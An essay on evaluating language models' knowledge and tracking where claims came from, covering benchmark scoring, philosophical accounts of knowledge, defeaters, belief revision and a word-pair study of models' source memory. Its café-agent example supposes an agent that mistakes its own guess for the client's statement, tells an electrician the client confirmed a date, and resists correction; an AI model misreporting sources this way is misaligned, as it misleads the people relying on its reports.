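# Evaluating what a language model knows and tracking where the knowledge came from

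## What a knowledge test measures and what source tracking adds

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of training text well. Facts in that text leave traces in the weights, so a model can often name the capital of Mongolia when given only the question. Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights alone. Contextual knowledge is what it takes from the text it is given at the time, such as the user's messages, a pasted contract, or the results of a web search.

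An answer can mix information from different sources, and it rarely shows which part came from which. Knowledge evaluation tests whether a model's answers are correct and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Source tracking keeps or recovers the link between a claim and where it came from. A claim's provenance is its origin and the steps that carried it from there to the answer.

### How a conversation reaches the model

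Each message in a conversation is a turn. It may come from the user, the model, a tool such as a search engine, or the system, meaning the developer's standing instructions. The model receives all the turns as one long string of tokens. Chat software puts a short label before each turn to mark its source, and these role labels are the model's clearest clue to who wrote what.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. When a long job exceeds the window, the software around the model has to drop older turns or replace them with a summary, which may keep a fact but omit who supplied it.

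A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector for the token, often thousands of numbers long, called the token's hidden state. The hidden state reflects the token itself and information the model has drawn from earlier tokens. The model also stores some results of processing earlier tokens (their "keys" and "values") in a key-value cache, so it can use them for later tokens without repeating the work. The cache has no separate field for authorship, so any difference between a user's sentence and the model's own must be encoded in the keys and values.

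Researchers look for such differences with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the model copied a name from a document or recalled it. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

### Scoring the answers

In a knowledge evaluation, the evaluators write questions with known answers, ask a model to answer them, grade the replies and add up the grades. Some also ask the model how confident it is and compare its confidence with its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence.

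A current example is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent drafted the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. The model being tested gets no documents or tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

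With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the headline score is

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

On the index, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and an abstention scores zero, so models with similar accuracy can get very different scores. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus 36 percent. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81 percent of the questions it did not get right, or about half the whole test, which put its index near −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out an odd consequence of the formula, which is that a model that declined every question would score 0 and would have come fourth of the 36 models they tested.

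Models have improved a great deal since. On v1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 46. These scores are not comparable with those of 2025 because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, though that change lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent. If the published formula still holds, its score of 46 means that it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and low rate of wrong answers imply that it got only about 59 percent right and fewer than 5 percent wrong. Which of these two models is better to rely on depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

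None of these grades depends on where an answer came from. The designers wanted questions about a topic in general, so they rewrote or removed those that depended on a particular text. They rewrote a question about the error "in the example of super.prop" as one about JavaScript, and removed a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. Law was the main exception, because a legal question may have to name the section of a statute.

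When a model has no documents or tools, a right answer has to come from its weights, unless it is a lucky guess. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such tests of recall from tests on a supplied text and tests with a search tool. Its 1,000 questions come with reference web pages that establish the right answer, and a model gets the mark whether or not it was trained on those pages. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise reports separate scores for grounding in a supplied text, for parametric knowledge and for search. For the parametric part, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) admits only questions whose answers Wikipedia explicitly supports, on the reasoning that models are likely to have been trained on Wikipedia. That assumption is sensible for models in general, but it doesn't establish how a particular model learned a particular answer.

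In ordinary use, nobody arranges this separation. An assistant partway through a task can draw on the user's messages, several retrieved pages, its own earlier guesses and its weights, and a correct answer could come from any of them.

### Whether a right answer is enough for knowledge

Philosophers have long argued over what a true belief needs to count as knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five philosophers' definitions and worked out what each would require of a language model. They say a model "believes" a proposition if it has high confidence in it relative to the alternatives. The philosophers named below are the ones they associate with each definition.

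| Philosopher | A model knows a proposition when | Does a justification or origin matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Sartwell | it is true, and the model believes it, believes all that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | No |
| Austin | the same holds with high probability, for the consequences that are relevant | No |
| Nozick | it is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification for it | Yes: sound reasoning or a source |
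| Zagzebski | it is true, and the model believes it only because of a process that aims at truth | Yes: a reliable route to the belief |
| Williamson | it is in the model's store of knowledge, since knowledge has no simpler parts | No |

Fierro and colleagues tested some of these definitions on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. These answers are inconsistent, so by Sartwell's definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. By Austin's definition it does, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is almost always right. It also does by Nozick's, because when the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model went through the features of mammals and its steps were correct.

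This last verdict shows that the demand for a justification may have little to do with where the knowledge came from. A sound explanation written on request is a reason to accept the claim, but it is not evidence of how the model acquired it. The test that Fierro and colleagues propose for Nozick's definition accepts either this kind of reasoning or a training text that states the proposition, and only the training text would involve source tracking.

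Zagzebski's definition is harder to satisfy. Testers would have to trace the answer to training data and show, perhaps with a probe, that the model distinguishes reliable data from unreliable data. If the answer came from a reliable document in the context window, they would have to examine the model's internal workings to show that it used that document. Fierro and colleagues regard the right way to test this as an open question. These requirements are motivated by a famous kind of counterexample that goes back to the philosopher Edmund Gettier. A man sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by luck, and a test that graded only his answer would mark it correct.

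Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, about definitions of knowledge. Zagzebski's definition had the most support, with 62 percent of the philosophers and 57 percent of the computer scientists agreeing with it. The groups split over defining knowledge as plain true belief, which 49 percent of the philosophers rejected and 52 percent of the computer scientists accepted. Yet most of the research on models' knowledge that the paper reviews follows the true-belief pattern, and much of it tests whether a model knows a fact without testing whether it knows what follows from that fact. The survey is small, and its wording left out Sartwell's requirement of consistency, which may have made his true-belief definition look weaker than it is. The survey is also about what the word "knowledge" means, so it cannot settle whether a model that keeps track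 of its sources does better work.

### Five questions in one

"Where did this come from?" is several questions, and they need different evidence. Suppose that a teacher is making a poster with an assistant. She writes that the Moon is 3,457 kilometres across, having swapped two digits. The assistant finds a NASA fact sheet that gives 3,475. Twenty turns later it writes that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across, a little over a quarter of the Earth's width. Someone who asks where that came from could mean any of these:

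- Who said it in the conversation? The search tool returned the figure, and the teacher gave a different one. A complete transcript settles the matter. If the assistant writes "as you told me", it is wrong about the source though right about the Moon.
- Did the text or the weights supply it? The fact sheet was in the context window, but the model could probably have produced 3,475 without it. An experimenter could put a false figure into the sheet and see whether the answer follows.
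- Which document supports it? The fact sheet does, and so does any good encyclopedia, including one that the model never read. A reader can check this by comparing the texts.
- Which training data taught it? If the weights supplied the figure, the model learned it from somewhere, perhaps from thousands of pages. Finding them takes access to the training data.
- By what chain of steps did the model reach the answer? "A little over a quarter" need not appear in any source. The model may have taken two diameters, divided one by the other and rounded, and a full account would list both figures and the division.

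Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. For example, the transcript may show that the tool returned 3,475 without showing whether the model took the figure from that output or already knew it.

### Supporting and contributing sources

Researchers have used "attribution" to mean both finding citations and tracing training data. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) separate these two meanings in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

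A supporting (or "corroborative") source backs a claim, whether or not the model used it. The source may contain the claim word for word, paraphrase it or logically imply it. Checking this requires only the claim and the source, so the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had written it.

A contributing source ("contributive") is one that caused the model to produce the claim. A counterfactual check compares a model trained on a data set *D* with one trained on *D* without the document *s*. One version measures how much the model's loss on the answer changes, that is, how much more or less probable the answer becomes. Worledge and colleagues propose another, which compares the meaning of the two models' answers. If the original answer was that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across, and the model trained without *s* answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", then *s* contributed.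 If it answers "3,475,000 metres", *s* did not, because the length is the same.

Their example of a lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract shows that the sources that contributed to a text can differ from the sources that support it. The model may borrow wording from contracts in its training data that were meant for another country. The lawyer would want to know this, because the borrowed terms may be unlawful where the tenant lives. The local tenancy law can support a clause in the draft even if the law came into force after the model's training ended and so could not have contributed to the draft.

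Worledge and colleagues define contributing sources for training data only, but the same reasoning applies to a document in the context window. Checking whether such a document contributed takes little compute, since one can delete it, run the model again and compare the answers. Retraining a large model once for every training document is infeasible, and Worledge and colleagues also doubt whether a single document has a noticeable effect at that scale. If a thousand pages give the Moon's diameter, removing any one of them will probably change nothing, so under a strict reading of the definition none of them contributed. The researchers suggest studying the influence of groups of documents instead.

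Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, argue that as AI systems take on autonomous, multi-turn work, evaluating what they know is not enough, and that tracking where the knowledge came from "may matter equally" (in their conclusion, it is "equally essential"). In psychology, reality monitoring means distinguishing what one perceived from what one produced oneself. Their experiment had a model judge whether a word was its own or the user's, so it bears on who said what in the conversation, while their claim as worded covers any source of knowledge.

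## The argument that testing answers is not enough

Ranjan and colleagues worry about three things that a model may do if it loses track of its sources. It may cite its own inventions as facts from the user, fail to update when someone corrects it, or misreport how much authority a claim has. They don't turn these worries into a step-by-step argument, but their conclusion seems to need four premises:

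1. Evaluators compute a knowledge score from a model's answers to questions about content, such as what a law requires or when a parcel will arrive.
2. Different histories can lead to the same answers, and then the score cannot separate them.
3. What the model should do next depends on the history. It affects what to withdraw when a source fails, how much two matching reports count, and whose word has authority.
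4. In long autonomous work, no person is on hand to restore a history that the model has lost.

If these premises are true, testing content alone cannot show that a model is fit for such work. The premises do not sufficiently support the further claim that source tracking may matter just as much.

### One date with three histories

Suppose a café owner asks an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools) to manage the refitting of her kitchen. The agent's notes contain the line "oven arrives 12 March", and it now has to book an electrician to connect the oven. The date may have come from the owner's first message, from the supplier's order page, or from a guess the agent made ten turns earlier, when it needed a date for a draft schedule and assumed delivery would take two weeks.

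An evaluator who asks when the oven arrives will get the answer "12 March" in all three cases. If the oven comes that day, the agent gets credit each time, even for the guess. More generally, any score based on the model's answers *a* and its stated confidences *c* is a function *f*(*a*, *c*), so two histories that lead to the same *a* and *c* get the same score.

Answers often carry some trace of their histories. Guesses are wrong more often than a supplier's dates, so an agent that guesses a lot will score lower over many tasks, though its total won't show which dates were guesses. An agent's confidence can also preserve part of the history, for example if it gives its guesses 50 percent and the order page's dates 95 percent. But it might be 80 percent confident in one date because the owner gave it and 80 percent confident in another because it was on the order page. If the page turns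 out to be faulty, the agent should lower its confidence only in the second date. Ranjan and colleagues make a similar point about existing calibration benchmarks, which they argue cannot detect a failure of source memory. The model's hidden states may differ even where its answers and confidence match, but a score computed from the answers doesn't use them.

The agent should respond to the same news differently in the three cases:

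| News | The owner stated the date | The order page returned it | The agent guessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier reports that the order page has been showing wrong dates | Keep the date | Withdraw it and ask the supplier | Ask the supplier, which it should have done anyway |
| The supplier emails to say that the oven will come on 16 March | Tell the owner that her date no longer holds | Replace the date | Replace the date |
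| The electrician asks who confirmed 12 March | Name the owner | Name the supplier | Admit that nobody did |

### Withdrawing a claim when its source fails

Someone might object that a claim's origin does not settle whether it is true. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A guess can be right, and the oven may well arrive on 12 March even though the order page was faulty.

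The philosopher John Pollock drew a distinction that helps answer this. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he explains that much good reasoning is defeasible, which means that the premises support the conclusion but further information could force the thinker to retract it. He calls such information a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. For example, if someone has seen only white swans and concluded that all swans are white, seeing a black swan gives them a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in a given case.

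In Pollock's example of undercutting, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white. Simon, who is very reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's word is no longer a good reason to believe the claim, but Simon has given no reason to think it is false, since even an incompetent ornithologist might be right by accident.

The news about the order page also undercuts the agent's reason for believing that the oven is coming on 12 March. The agent should go back to whatever it had reason to believe before it looked at the page, and then check, rather than conclude that the oven is *not* coming that day. So the argument is consistent with the view that origin doesn't settle truth. It requires only that origin affects which reasons the agent still has.

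Pollock holds that a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. If the owner and the order page both gave 12 March, the agent can keep the date despite the fault in the page, unless the owner had read it there herself. The agent can't work this out if it recorded only one source. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In Pollock's example, Herbert's statement undermines the belief that all swans are white, and Simon's remark then reinstates it. Similarly, if the supplier writes an hour later that the fault affected only refrigerators, the agent should restore its date, which it can't do if it has deleted the date along with the reason for it.

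Scott Sturgeon argues that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a belief about what the original belief was based on. Casullo (2016) rejects this in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. Even if Casullo is right, and the news undermines the justification for the date whether or not the agent remembers consulting the page, the agent still has the practical problem of finding out that it should check this date.

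### Counting the same evidence twice

Sources also matter when nothing has gone wrong with them. Suppose that the agent begins by thinking that 12 March is as likely as not to be the delivery date, so the odds are even, or 1 to 1. The order page then shows 12 March. Suppose also that the page is four times as likely to show this date if it is right as if it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

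new odds = old odds × P(report | date is right) / P(report | date is wrong)

The odds are now 4 to 1, which is a probability of 4/5, or 80 percent.

Next, the agent copies the date into a summary of its progress. The owner reads the summary and writes, "Great, so the oven comes on the 12th." The date has now appeared three times. If the agent treats each appearance as fresh evidence, it will multiply the odds by four each time:

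| Appearances treated as separate reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

The right figure is still 80 percent, because the summary and the owner's message would have repeated whatever date the page showed. Once the agent has seen the page, each repetition is equally likely whether the date is right or wrong, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Three independent reports of this quality would justify 98.5 percent. Many real cases fall between these extremes. If the owner had relied partly on the page and partly on a phone call with the driver, her message would be some evidence, but less than an independent report.

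The difference can change what the agent should do. Suppose a visit from the electrician on the wrong day costs £300, and waiting for the supplier to confirm the date costs £20. At 80 percent, booking now has an expected loss of £60, so the agent should wait. At 94 percent, the expected loss is about £18, so it should book. A single copied line can therefore make the agent book when it should wait.

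The agent's own guess is a more extreme case. If the guess added no information, the odds should have stayed at 1 to 1. But if the agent later found the guess in its notes and mistook it for a report from the order page, it would raise its estimate from 50 to 80 percent without having learned anything.

### Whose word has authority

Suppose the owner's message gives 12 March and the order page gives 16 March. Pollock describes a similar conflict. Jones comes into a windowless room and says it is raining, and then Smith comes in and says it is not. If both are reliable and the listener has no other evidence, each report defeats the other, and the listener should form no belief about whether it is raining.

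The agent can often do better than this, because its sources have authority over different things. The supplier knows when its van will come, and the owner decides when someone will be at the café to let the driver in. If she wrote that delivery has to be on the 12th, she was setting a requirement, and the agent should ask the supplier to move the delivery. If she wrote that she thought it was the 12th, the agent should tell her that the date is now the 16th. So what the owner meant by her message may matter, as well as who sent it.

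If the date was the agent's guess, there is no conflict to resolve, and the agent should replace it with the date on the order page. But an agent that mistook its guess for something the owner had said might keep 12 March and press the supplier to meet a deadline that nobody had set. Ranjan and colleagues are concerned about this kind of failure to accept correction. The agent might also tell the electrician that the client had confirmed the date, and the electrician would have no reason to doubt it.

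### When nobody supplies the missing history

In a short chat, the owner could correct much of this herself. If she read "as you told me, the oven arrives on 12 March", she could reply that she hadn't said that. But an agent that works alone for hours may have booked the electrician, the plasterer and the health inspector before she reads anything. Long tasks also tend to depend on what was done earlier in them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, the typical multi-hour task is to debug a complex system, where new problems "only make sense if you know what you already tried". METR does not claim that its time horizons show how long agents work without supervision.

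If the software around the model has kept a full transcript, the agent can also restore a lost history without a person's help, by searching the transcript for the first mention of 12 March. The fourth premise is therefore true mainly of agents whose software has dropped the early turns or summarised them without recording who said what, and of agents that have the transcript but don't consult it. The premise is a reason to keep a record of sources somewhere, but it doesn't show that the model itself has to remember them.

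### Whether a rational thinker has to remember its reasons

People seem to manage without a record of where their knowledge came from. Most people who believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia couldn't say where they learned it, and nobody thinks they're irrational. Perhaps a model can also be rational without a record of its sources.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended forgetting of this kind in his book *Change in View* (1986). Feldman (1989) explains in *Review of Change in View* that Harman compared two theories of how people should revise their beliefs. On the foundations theory, people must keep track of their original justifications and abandon any belief that lacks an adequate one. On the coherence theory, they should abandon a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. Harman preferred the coherence theory. He thought that people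 generally can't remember their justifications, so they would have to give up most of their beliefs under the foundations theory. He also thought they shouldn't try to remember them, because that would clutter their minds with information they don't need.

Harman also drew on psychological experiments in which people kept a belief after losing all the evidence for it. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports experiments of this kind. Participants read two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. The researchers then explained that the case studies were fictitious, but the participants' beliefs about firefighters tended to persist. This is good evidence about how people think, but it gives little reason to think that way. An agent that reasoned like this would keep believing a delivery date it had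 read on an order page after learning that the page was broken.

*Harman's Hardness Arguments* (Millgram 1991) uses the term "hardness argument" for reasoning like Harman's, which concludes that one of two methods is the rational one because the other is too hard. But a method that is too hard for a person may be easy for a computer. For example, software can easily store the source of every date in a project. A model still has to find the right entry and take account of it, and its context window is limited. Even so, the limits of human memory do not show that a model's software should discard its sources.

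#### Forgotten evidence

Philosophers also discuss forgetting as a problem for internalism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on factors within the believer's own perspective. In *Internalism Exposed*, Goldman (1999) objects that people have forgotten the good evidence they once had for many of their justified beliefs. If those beliefs are still justified, it isn't obvious what in the believer's present perspective could justify them.

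Internalists have several replies. One is that a vivid memory, or a general belief that one's memory is reliable, can serve as evidence now. Goldman answers that this can't fully explain why the belief is justified, because someone who first learned the same thing from a disreputable source could have an equally vivid memory. Barnett, in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, describes a less restrictive internalism that also takes past mental states into account. McCain (2015), in *Is forgotten evidence a problem for evidentialism?*, holds that a justified belief must have some support from evidence the person still has.

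Goldman's position both supports and complicates the argument for source tracking. It implies that two people with the same belief and the same memory can differ in justification because of where they learned it, so a belief's origin matters. But it also implies that a believer can be justified without remembering the origin. If that is right, an agent might need good sources rather than a record of them. I think an agent can act on a date from a good source without remembering the source, until it learns that one of its sources has failed. Then it needs to know which dates came from that source.

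Feldman takes a position between Harman's and the foundations theory. He points out that a new justification can replace a lost one. He no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. By contrast, his belief that it will be sunny for next Sunday's family picnic would be unjustified if he had no forecast and no track record of being right about such things.

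A knowledge score could provide the kind of track record Feldman has in mind. If tests show that a model is right about capital cities 99 percent of the time, it can rely on its answer about Australia without knowing which training text the answer came from. This works less well for the delivery date. Suppose the agent's notes contain 100 dates, of which 60 came from order pages and are right 95 percent of the time, while 40 were guesses and are right 30 percent of the time. In total, 57 + 12 = 69 of the dates are right. An agent that had lost the sources could give every date a confidence of 69 percent and be perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence would be too low for the dates from order pages and far too high for the guesses. An agent that still had the sources could act on the 60 dates from order pages and check the 40 guesses.

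#### The cost of keeping a record

Gärdenfors (2011), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, first published in 1990, makes an economic case for the coherence theory. He says it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and that the effort far outweighs the benefits because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. How far this applies to an agent depends on the stakes. If the order page is wrong about one order in a hundred, and acting on a wrong date costs £300, then knowing which dates to recheck could be worth up to £3 per date. A short label in the agent's notes costs much less than that. For a passing remark about the weather, even a label may not be worth adding.

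Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, replies that Gärdenfors does not analyze how much computation is involved. Doyle had designed an early truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for its beliefs. He calculates that when each belief depends only on the presence of other beliefs, the time needed for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Gärdenfors's preferred method ranks beliefs by how reluctant the thinker should be to give them up, and its update time can grow exponentially. These results concern programs that reason with explicit logical rules, so they give little idea of how much computation a language model would need to keep such a record. But they show that doing without recorded reasons does not necessarily take less computation.

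Gärdenfors also argues that the ranking can replace recorded reasons. Suppose someone believes that it is raining today and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then learns that it is not raining. They should also give up the belief about the hat if rain is Oscar's only reason to wear it, but keep that belief if he wears the hat in all weather. Gärdenfors shows that a suitable ranking can produce the right result in both cases. But it can do so only if it reflects the connection between the rain and the hat, which is the kind of information that a record of reasons would contain. Doyle argues that keeping such a ranking up to date would take about as much work as keeping the reasons.

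*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* claims to prove that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. *Belief Revision* argues that the best-known coherence theory fails because rational revision has to take account of the arguments behind a thinker's beliefs, as well as the beliefs and their logical relations. The argument for source tracking doesn't depend on which paper is right. Doyle points out that a system can record its reasons and use them for explanations and updates without having to abandon every belief whose reason is missing. The café agent could keep an old date that nobody has challenged, as Harman would advise, and still look up its source when the order page fails.

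### A question about sources is also a test question

Tests can measure whether a model remembers where its information came from. "Who gave you the delivery date?" has a right answer, and an evaluator with the transcript can mark it as easily as a question about Mongolia. Ranjan and colleagues used questions of this kind in their experiment, and they recommend that evaluations of multi-turn and agentic systems include assessments of source memory. The argument is therefore an objection to tests that ask only about content, and not to behavioural testing in general, which judges a model by what it says and does.

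An evaluator can also test whether an agent tracks its sources without asking it about them. She could run the café task three times, with the date coming from the owner in one run, the order page in another and the agent's own guess in the third, and each time tell the agent that the order page is faulty. An agent that tracks its sources should withdraw the date from the order page and keep the one from the owner. A direct question would not test whether the agent uses what it knows about its sources, because it might correctly name the order page and then book the electrician anyway.

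Testing whether an agent completes long tasks will catch poor source tracking if the tasks include sources that fail, copies that look like separate reports, or conflicts over who has authority. But METR describes its own tasks as self-contained, well specified, and much cleaner than most real work. An agent could do well on tasks like these without ever having to stop relying on something it had been told. If it did fail, the result alone would not show whether it had lost track of a source or made some other mistake.

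### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The premises support the weak conclusion that content tests are not sufficient. If two agents can give the same answers but only one can respond correctly to the next piece of news, an evaluator cannot learn from those answers which agent to trust with the job. The fourth premise isn't strictly necessary for this conclusion, but it explains why the difference between the agents matters more when an agent works alone. The objections from forgetting narrow the conclusion without overturning it, because an agent can safely forget where it learned many stable, well-tested facts, but not where it got a date that may change.

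The strong conclusion is that source tracking matters as much as knowledge. When Ranjan and colleagues call source tracking "equally essential", they may mean only that an agent needs both, which is close to the weak conclusion. If they mean that errors about sources do as much harm as errors about facts, they need evidence of how often each kind of error happens and how harmful it is. Their experiment, which used word pairs, does not measure this, and they leave open whether the results extend to retrieved documents and tool outputs.

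The relative importance of knowledge and source tracking probably varies with the work. Knowledge matters far more for a model that answers one-off questions about geography, and its users may never need to know which training text a capital city came from. The café agent can't get the delivery date from general knowledge, and much depends on whether the date came from the supplier or from a guess. To show that knowledge and source tracking matter equally in some kind of work, researchers would have to give agents realistic long tasks, correct factual errors in one set of runs and source errors in another, and compare how much the results improve.

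## Can a model tell its own words from the user's?

The standard account of reality monitoring in people comes from a 1981 paper by the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye. On their account, people infer where a memory came from by what it is like, because the memory has no label that gives its source. Memories of things they perceived tend to contain more sensory detail and more of the setting, while memories of things they imagined tend to contain more traces of the mental work of imagining them. A man who wonders whether he told his sister about a party or only planned to may remember her laugh and the noise in the kitchen and conclude that he told her. If he remembers only choosing his words, he will probably conclude that he didn't. In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the account to source monitoring in general, which includes telling two outside sources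 apart, as when someone tries to remember which of two friends recommended a film.

This kind of inference fails when a memory has misleading features. People who hear a list such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often report later that they also heard "sleep", which was not on the list. Ranjan and colleagues explain that the word comes to mind so easily that people retain little memory of the effort of producing it, so they take it for a word they heard. In a study with similar material, people tended to mistake imagined words for perceived ones, and they were as confident in these mistakes as in their correct answers about imagined words.

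A language model seems better placed than a person to tell its own words from someone else's. As long as the conversation fits in the context window, the model has every turn word for word, labeled by role. It could identify the speaker by checking this record instead of inferring the source from how a memory feels. The experiments test how well models do this.

### The word-pair task

Ranjan and colleagues adapted a task that psychologists use with people. In half of the trials, the user's turn contained two words, such as "bread" and "butter", and the model had to copy the second. In the other half, it contained "bread" and a blank, and the model had to fill the blank with a word of its own. The model then rated how related the two words were, judged whether the second word was "external" (provided in the task) or "internal" (imagined by the model), and rated its confidence in that judgment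 from 1 to 6.

The researchers tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion. At each size, one version had extra training to make it work well when stored at lower numerical precision. The other two models were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4, the largest of the six. All six date from late 2024 or the first half of 2025, so they are well behind the models of late 2026.

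The three designs differ in how much conversation lies between the word pair and the question about its source:

- In Single-Turn, the model completes the pair and answers all the questions in one reply.
- In Trial-Chain, each step has its own turn, so the question about the source comes two turns after the pair.
- In Episodic-Chain, the model works through 10 or 20 pairs and only then enters a test phase. For each pair, it sees the first word again and has to judge where the second word came from.

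Experiment 1 used Single-Turn and Trial-Chain. Experiment 2 used Episodic-Chain, with and without feedback on each answer. Ranjan and colleagues include both pairs and test questions in the set size, so "set size 20" means 10 pairs and 10 questions. They ran 200 conversations for each model in each condition, which gave 72,000 judgments in total.

### Results when the pair is still in view

In Experiment 1, every model correctly identified every word it had generated. Ranjan and colleagues do not consider this an impressive feat of memory, because the model had just written the word and it was still in the context window.

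Llama 3.3 correctly identified the source of 94.4 percent of user-supplied words in Single-Turn and all of them in Trial-Chain, while the ordinary 12-billion-parameter Gemma did so for only 47.9 percent in Trial-Chain. The best predictor of a mistake was a failure to copy the word. If the user supplied "butter" and the model wrote "toast", the odds that it would then judge the source correctly were about 47 times lower. Ranjan and colleagues call these failures "reading hallucinations". The judgments that followed may not have been mistakes about the source, though, because a model that wrote "toast" and answered "internal" got no credit even though "toast" was its own word. The researchers describe the question as ill-posed in such cases.

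They conclude that models judge sources well once these copying failures are set aside, citing a statistical model that predicts at least 90.9 percent accuracy for supplied words that were copied correctly. The raw counts for the ordinary 12-billion-parameter Gemma are less encouraging. In Single-Turn, it copied only 53 of 144 supplied words correctly and judged the source of all 53 correctly. In Trial-Chain, it copied 129 correctly but judged the source of only 69 of those correctly, which is close to chance. Evidently, this model could copy a word from the user and, two turns later, attribute it to itself. Across both designs, it judged the source correctly for 122 of the 182 correctly copied words, or 67 percent.

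The perfect scores on self-generated words also need some caution, because a model that answered "internal" every time would get all of them right. In Trial-Chain, this Gemma answered "internal" for all of its own words and about half of the user's, so its perfect score came partly from a preference for that answer.

### Results after a delay

In Experiment 2 the pattern reversed, and models did better on supplied words than on their own. The table's last column is the unweighted average of the two accuracies, where a model that guessed would score 50 percent.

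| Condition | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| Both together | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

The models misjudged many words that they had copied correctly, so failures to copy do not explain these errors. Without feedback, they were right about 79.1 percent of the correctly copied words and 67.9 percent of the others. With feedback, they did slightly worse on the words they had copied correctly.

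Ranjan and colleagues use Johnson and Raye's theory to interpret the advantage for supplied words. A model could look at the pair while it was in view, but after a delay it would have to rely on the features of what it had stored, which would be richer for supplied words. They add that feedback narrowed the gap by improving the models' judgments of their own words, not just by changing how readily the models gave each answer.

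The averages in the table suggest a simpler explanation, that the model may have mostly guessed and feedback changed which answer it guessed more often. With feedback, accuracy on supplied words fell by about 20 points and accuracy on self-generated words rose by about 18, so the average hardly changed.

### Telling discrimination from a preferred answer

Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer with a measure called *d′* ("d prime"). Here a hit is a self-generated word that the model calls "internal", and a false alarm is a supplied word that it calls "internal". The formula is

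*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(25%) is about −0.67. A model that cannot tell the sources apart has a *d′* of 0.

Suppose a conversation has five of the model's words and five of the user's, and the model calls four of its own words and one of the user's "internal". Rates of 0 or 100 percent would make z infinite, so Ranjan and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a response to each count and one trial to each total. The hit rate becomes 4.5/6, or 75 percent, and the false-alarm rate becomes 1.5/6, or 25 percent. So *d′* is 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35. With this correction, classifying all ten words correctly gives a *d′* of about 2.77.

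Suppose a model answers "external" 70 percent of the time, whatever the word. It labels 30 percent of both the supplied words and its own "internal", so its *d′* is z(30%) − z(30%) = 0. It will still get 70 percent of the supplied words right and only 30 percent of its own, which can be mistaken for a large advantage for supplied words.

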